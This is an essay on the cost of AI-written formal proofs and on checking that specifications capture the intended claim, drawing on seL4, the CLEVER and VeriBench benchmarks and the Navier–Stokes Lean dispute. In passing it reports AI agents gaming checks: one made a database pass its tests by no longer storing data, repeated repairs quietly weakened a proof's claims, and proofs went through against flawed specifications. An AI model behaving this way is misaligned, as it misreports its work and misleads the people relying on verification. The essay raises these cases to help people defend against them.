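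Repairing a proof usually costs less than starting again, at least while an agent is still writing it. On claims about small C programs, the agent that Afonso and colleagues tested cost 8 cents per goal when it repaired its failed attempts and 19 cents when it had to restart after each error.

Human time can cost far more than tokens. In *GCD* (2026), researchers used Claude Code to verify the Go programming language's code for greatest common divisors. They spent about two person-weeks, or about $10,000 at Heiser's rate, mostly on understanding the code and the generated proof and tidying the proof. The agent first assumed that the code was correct and tried to prove it. After repeated prompting, it found that the code deviated from an algorithm that others had verified, and it was then able to prove a corrected version. When the researchers asked it in April 2026 to adapt that proof to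 the uncorrected code, it failed.

Repeated repairs to a proof can also change the claim it proves. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a proof, developed with ChatGPT's help, about a system of two water tanks. Each edit had seemed acceptable at the time, but a later comparison with the original outline found changes to definitions, assumptions and the main claims. Somebody therefore has to compare the claim with the original after every repair, which adds to the cost.

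### How often the proof has to change

The proof of a stable kernel needs few repairs, so the kernel's owners pay most of the cost once and can spread it over many years. For a program that changes every working day, repairs can soon cost more than the original proof. If each of 250 changes a year took 1% of the original effort, a year of repairs would take 2.5 times as much effort as the first proof. If each took 17%, as the reply capability did, a year of repairs would take more than 40 times as much.

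For a small program, updating the proof after a change need not cost more than regenerating the program and proof from scratch. Regenerating the Djinnlang compressor and its proof every working day would cost about $2,200 a year with GPT-6 Astra and $59,000 with Claude. Djinnlang's translator took several days to generate, so its developers couldn't regenerate it daily.

If developers retrain a model every few months, they pay the full computing cost of a robustness proof each time. The proof depends on the network's exact weights, and retraining changes most of them, so the verifier has to start over. No person has to find new lemmas, however. If the theorem covers every network of a given design, as in the work on compact proofs, it still holds after retraining and only the calculation has to run again. The new bound may be much worse, though, if the new network works differently. Proofs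 about the software that confines a model don't depend on its weights, so they remain valid unless that software changes.

Every change also means checking the proofs again. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote 1.6 million lines of Rocq about xv6, a small operating system. The team pays little attention to what most of the proofs look like, but it watches how long they take to check, because slow proofs delay everything the agents do next.

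### Adding up the cost

Over the life of a verified program, the cost has five parts:

```
total  =  S + D + W + (C × number of builds) + (R × number of changes)
```

| Term | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| S, writing the specification | Four person-months for seL4's abstract specification, or about $80,000 | Measured |
| D, finding and stating the lemmas | Part of the 6.4 person-years that seL4's invariants took | Unknown |
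| W, proving the stated lemmas | $0.18 to $13.90 per goal | Measured on small programs, estimated for seL4 |
| C, checking all the proofs once | At most 563 core-hours for Fermat's Last Theorem | Measured |
| R, repairing the proofs after a change | From a few days to two person-years for changes to seL4 | Measured for people, unknown for AI agents |

For seL4, S and W together are about $0.1 million to $1.1 million at 2026 prices. The total cost could be far higher because it also includes D and every repair.

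D may be modest. Djinnlang's translator cost only 93 cents per required statement, including the code, the helper lemmas and the proofs, which is within the range that other researchers paid for proof writing alone. But seL4's invariants depend on one another across the whole kernel, so having an agent find them may cost much more.

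## Checking that the right claim was proved

A proof that takes little work to produce is useful only if it proves the claim people wanted. A proof checker can't determine whether it does, even for a task as familiar as sorting a list of numbers.

### Five conditions for sorting

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser specifies sorting by adding one condition at a time. Call the input A and the result R. Until the last condition is in place, a wrong program can satisfy every condition so far:

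| Condition added | A wrong program that satisfies all conditions so far | Its result for [1, 0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| R is a list of integers | Return an empty list | [] |
| R is as long as A | Return A unchanged | [1, 0, 1] |
| No element of R is smaller than the one before it | Return 0, 1, 2 and so on | [0, 1, 2] |
| Every element of R occurs in A | Repeat the smallest element of A | [0, 0, 0] |
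| Every integer occurs as often in R as in A | None | Only [0, 1, 1] is possible |

An agent could prove that each wrong program meets the conditions up to its row. The proof checker would correctly accept all four proofs, because they are valid.

The fourth condition is the easiest to mistake for the last one needed. Adding its reverse, that every element of A occurs in R, would rule out [0, 0, 0] but still allow [0, 0, 1], which is Heiser's example of a wrong result that passes the first four conditions. Heiser describes the fifth condition only in words, expecting to make a mistake in anything more formal.

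The fifth condition makes the second and fourth unnecessary, since lists with the same counts have the same length and the same elements. The whole specification is then:

```
for every list A of integers:
  no element of sort A is smaller than the one before it, and
  for every integer x, x occurs as often in sort A as in A
```

This specification is shorter than the four conditions that failed, and it allows only one result for each input. It still sets no limit on time or memory. A similar specification for sorting a list of people by age would also not determine the order of two people of the same age.

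All the failed versions were too weak, but a specification can also be too strong. Suppose someone means "if A is not empty, R starts with A's smallest element" but writes "A is not empty, and R starts with A's smallest element". No program can satisfy this for an empty list. People often discover such mistakes when they can't finish the proof.

An impossible assumption is more dangerous because it makes the proof easy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) repeats an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. Researchers asked a model to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean version is true for every x, and a prover could "verify" the false step.

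### How well AI agents state claims

Two studies seem to disagree about how well AI systems formalize the intended claim. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, found that agents' theorems scored at most 0.156 out of 1 for equivalence with reference theorems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, judged 98.8% of Claude's specifications valid on the CLEVER benchmark.

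The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, because both studies tested Codex with GPT-5.4:

| | VeriBench | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A Python program with a description and tests | A short description of one function |
| What it has to state | A set of theorems of its own choosing | One specification in a fixed format |
| Who judges the statement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The agent itself, and Lean |
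| Result for Codex with GPT-5.4 | Average score of 0.10 | 93% valid, 37% equivalent to the reference |

VeriBench's task is much more open-ended, because many things are true of any program and the agent has to guess which ones the benchmark's curators chose to state. A correct and useful theorem can score badly because the reference contains different ones. The 0.156 is also an average similarity rating, so it doesn't mean that 15.6% of the theorems were right. The ratings are uncertain too, because Miranda and colleagues did not calibrate the judge they used, although a different model's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with people's.

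The 98.8% has the opposite weakness. A specification counted as valid if Claude found it a defensible reading of the description, so Claude was mostly grading its own work, although the researchers inspected its arguments. The figure also combines three runs with different prompts, and in the third Claude could offer up to four versions. CLEVER's official test is much stricter, because the agent has to prove in Lean that its specification is equivalent to the reference. Claude passed that test on 41.6% of the 161 problems.

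But a correct specification can't be equivalent to an incorrect reference, and Sosso and colleagues found mistakes in 80 of the 161 references. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On the 80 problems without such mistakes, Claude proved equivalence for 65 (81%) and wrote a valid specification for 78 (98%). These are probably the best available bounds on how often Claude Opus 4.6 could correctly state a claim about a small function, given several tries. With one try and a simple prompt, the figures were 73% and 88%.

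Most of the gap between the two bounds comes from ambiguity. For example, a description may omit what the largest element of an empty list should be, so two sensible specifications can differ. Asking Claude for every defensible reading hardly helped, since only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote for 105 problems matched the reference.

People and Claude made different kinds of mistakes. The 80 flawed reference specifications were written by people, and 48 of them had errors in the Lean encoding, such as "and" in place of "if … then" or misplaced brackets. Almost all of Claude's errors were about meaning, and most left out a requirement. Such omissions are harder to notice because a missing requirement makes the proof easier. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references, so a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is right.

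Agents seem to do much worse when they have to describe a large existing system. Tolmach and Klaus report results from SysMoBench, a test in which models write formal descriptions of real distributed systems. The descriptions scored almost 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Claude's description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers, was essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A description of another system kept old votes that the real program overwrites.

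*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) leaves out six collections of test problems, mostly because models had derived the specifications from documentation or Python code. It keeps two collections that a model had translated from other verification languages, whose original specifications were already precise.

Models stronger than those in these studies are now available, so the error rates for small functions may have fallen. It is less clear that stronger models would help with large systems, where the agent often has to find out what the designers intended.

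### When a Lean proof differs from the paper

A mathematical result usually comes with a written proof as well as a statement, and the Lean version can be compared with both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a Lean proof made from a text may give no reason to believe the text's argument.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof shows that the claim is true, but the supplied proof is still wrong. An agent that only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts will repair or replace an argument whenever that is easier than following it.

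Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, prove that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. In unlimited space, the theorem covers only solutions whose energy stays bounded. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean proves this and dispute only whether the Lean proof also verifies the written paper.

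In one lemma, the paper and the Lean files differ in how smooth an input has to be:

```
paper:  to bound m derivatives of the output, use m + 4 derivatives of the input
Lean:   to bound m derivatives of the output, use m + 5 derivatives of the input
```

The Lean lemma is weaker because it needs more information about the input. They differ because the two proofs sum different series. In a second example, the paper bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure, and Lean proves a different bound by a different method.

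These mismatches are real, but they don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they aren't claiming that it is. They describe the series behind the paper's stronger lemma as convergent, as that step requires. The inputs involved have derivatives of every order, so the extra derivative always exists.

The paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops). This rules out any method that would work on every possible text, but it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

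OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply. It describes the Lean files as formalisations of the paper's "results", which is accurate for the main theorems and doubtful for some lemmas. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026), which appeared before the criticism, gives a good defence of the practice. Lee worked on a formal proof about packing spheres as densely as possible. The team replaced one very technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument for the same claim, because the original would have taken a long time to formalise. This is fine if the aim is to establish a theorem, but it becomes a problem when readers take the Lean proof as a reason to skip reviewing the paper.

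A separate dispute about Navier–Stokes is over whether OpenAI solved the right problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its official wording from 2000 allows an external force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts were interested in fluids without one. OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived force, and three mathematicians soon proved that its method can't work without that force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre thinks the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem" is still open.

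The Lean theorem matches the official Clay statement, which mathematicians had been able to read for 26 years, but it isn't the theorem most of them wanted. As in the sorting problem, the wording allowed an answer that few people had in mind, and an AI system found it.

### Where the remaining work lies

As proofs become easier to produce, Tolmach and Klaus think that specification and modelling now limit what people can verify. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several programs works, for instance, they have to decide whether "works" means that it never corrupts memory or that items leave in the order they arrived, and whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus's company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the answer. But the SysMoBench results support their view on large systems, and so does the experience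 of seL4's developers, who made hundreds of changes to their specifications during the first proof.

The evidence from small functions supports Tolmach and Klaus less, since Claude usually stated those claims correctly. Proving also remained difficult in VeriBench, where agents had an hour for each task. Codex proved only 24% of the theorems it stated, and Claude Code 11%. Newer agents have completed far harder proofs, so the bottleneck is probably shifting in the direction they describe, but the shift isn't complete for every kind of program.

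Keles worries about everything outside the proof, including definitions, models of the machine, and the checkers. Anyone can confirm a bug report by reproducing the one case it describes, but a theorem covers all cases, and one mistake in a definition can make it worthless. Keles also points out that readers used to trust projects such as CompCert partly because researchers staked their reputations on them and others reviewed the work, and that AI now produces proofs too fast for this.

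Some of these parts are riskier than others. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, while half of CLEVER's references, which people wrote for a published benchmark, were wrong. The two rates measure different things, but they suggest that reviewers should spend most of their time on definitions. Keles recommends that people stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties they proved. This would take little effort and would prevent a lot of confusion.

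DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, consider human attention the scarce resource. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of mathematicians reading, criticising and using it. They apply this to the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, 162 of them with Lean proofs. In their view, mathematicians now have to spend days on the definitions just to find out whether the AI understood the question.

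Euler's formula for solids with flat faces illustrates the difficulty of checking that the right claim was proved. Under the formula, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a hundred years to find a definition of "polyhedron" that excludes such cases. A machine-checked proof wouldn't have shortened that process much, because mathematicians were arguing about which solids the formula should cover.

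DeMillo and Lipton are right that reading time is limited, but they take the argument too far. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contradicts their prediction that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems. A proof checker checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so accepting a Lean proof does not mean trusting the model that wrote it, as they claim it does. They also consider an unreadable proof useless, which may be true for a mathematician who wants new ideas, but someone who opens a file from a stranger only needs the program not to crash.

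*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) gives a more convincing account of the 1979 argument. In that account, acceptance is social, as in the 1979 argument, but the discussion has moved from whether the proof is valid to whether the formal statement has the right meaning.

De Moura is more hopeful. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes his view of proofs as guardrails that let AI agents try changes engineers would otherwise avoid. Agents repeatedly rewrote the Lean version of zlib to make it faster, and Lean checked after every change that decompression still returned the original data. Because the theorem stayed the same, nobody had to reread all the code after each change. In the end it needed 4.57 seconds to compress a 212 MB test set, while a version written in Rust took 5.77. Other libraries were still faster, and the Lean version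 used more memory.

This is the best answer to the worry about attention, because people can read one statement and rely on it for hundreds of versions. It works especially well for compression, where the main requirement fits on one line. Lorica also mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by having it stop storing data. The database still passed every test. A proof would have prevented this only if the specification had required the database to store data.

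The disagreement is therefore about whether people have to read more as AI produces more. The reading needn't grow much when agents keep improving a program with a fixed purpose, but it grows with each new program or theorem when every one comes with new definitions, as in OpenAI's release.

### Ways to check a specification

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why software alone can't establish that a specification matches what somebody wants. A machine can only check the specification against a formal statement of what the person wants, and then the same question arises about that statement. At some point, a person has to judge that a formal statement means the right thing. But the second statement may be much easier to judge than the original specification, and most practical remedies depend on this.

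One remedy is to compare the statement with one in a trusted library, as Anthropic did when it derived Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. Many people have used Mathlib's definitions, so a mistake in a basic one would probably have caused trouble by now. This only works if the library already contains the claim, and libraries rarely contain claims about new programs. No library defines harm, so this method can't check a claim that an AI system is harmless.

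Another is to have two people or agents write specifications independently and prove them equivalent. For sorting, the second version could be a slow but obvious program:

```
for every list A:
  fast_sort A  =  slow_sort A

slow_sort:  move the smallest remaining element to the result,
            and repeat until none remain
```

A reader may find it easier to see that the slow program sorts than to check that a list of conditions correctly defines sorting. Proving the two specifications equivalent then rules out any mistake that only one of them contains.

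It can't catch a mistake they share. At least one agent in the CLEVER study proved equivalence for 73 problems, and five of those had a flawed reference or supporting definition. In some cases both specifications had the same bug. In others the equivalence was empty, because CLEVER's theorem has this form:

```
for every program f:
  f satisfies P on all inputs   exactly when   f satisfies Q on all inputs
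```

If two specifications P and Q count as equivalent whenever the same programs satisfy both, then two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent even when they are unrelated. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q on each input separately, or requiring an example of a program that satisfies each. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, 2026) avoids the problem of bad references by scoring 2,389 programming problems with a formal equivalence measure that needs no reference.

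Developers can also test a specification before anyone attempts a proof, by checking that it accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. For example, a specification for sorting should reject the output [0, 0, 1] for the input [1, 0, 1], because the output is in order but has too many 0s and too few 1s. Donaldson recommends fuzzing specifications, and considers this more important now that AI writes the proofs. When the specification includes a model of an existing program, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results.

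Testing takes little effort but misses many defects. An earlier team's automatic tests flagged 18 of CLEVER's problems as defective, while the later audit found 80 flawed references. Some specifications can't be run, because they make claims about infinitely many values. A stronger check is to prove that the specification allows only one result for each input, as Djinnlang requires. This would have caught the flaw in the first four conditions for sorting, which allow both [0, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 1]. It would still miss a specification that requires a list of zeros, because that allows only one result.

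To stop an agent from quietly weakening a claim, developers can lock the statement before the proof begins. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each Lean statement with the source document and requests new drafts until it approves one. The system then locks the statements before another part tries to prove them. The lock doesn't help if the model has approved a wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models judging specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

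The last remedy is to keep the part that people must read as short as possible. They don't need to read auxiliary lemmas, because the checker will reject any proof of a false lemma, and a true but useless lemma doesn't affect the final claim. A model can therefore suggest thousands of invariants without anybody reviewing them. The exception is a lemma that somebody wants to cite for its own sake, such as the one in OpenAI's paper that needs m + 4 derivatives.

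The reader has to check every definition that the final claim uses, then the definitions those depend on, until reaching ones that are already trustworthy. Suppose the claim is "for every list A, sort A is in order", but an agent has defined "in order" to mean that the first element is no larger than the last. The claim reads the same as it would with the correct definition, and every lemma about it can have a valid proof. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need this check.

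The amount of reading varies widely. A person reading 1,000 lines a day would need about five days for seL4's abstract specification, more than seven for the trusted text behind CompCert's theorem, and 26 for the specifications and processor model behind Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal. Reading the Signal proofs themselves would take almost 18 years.
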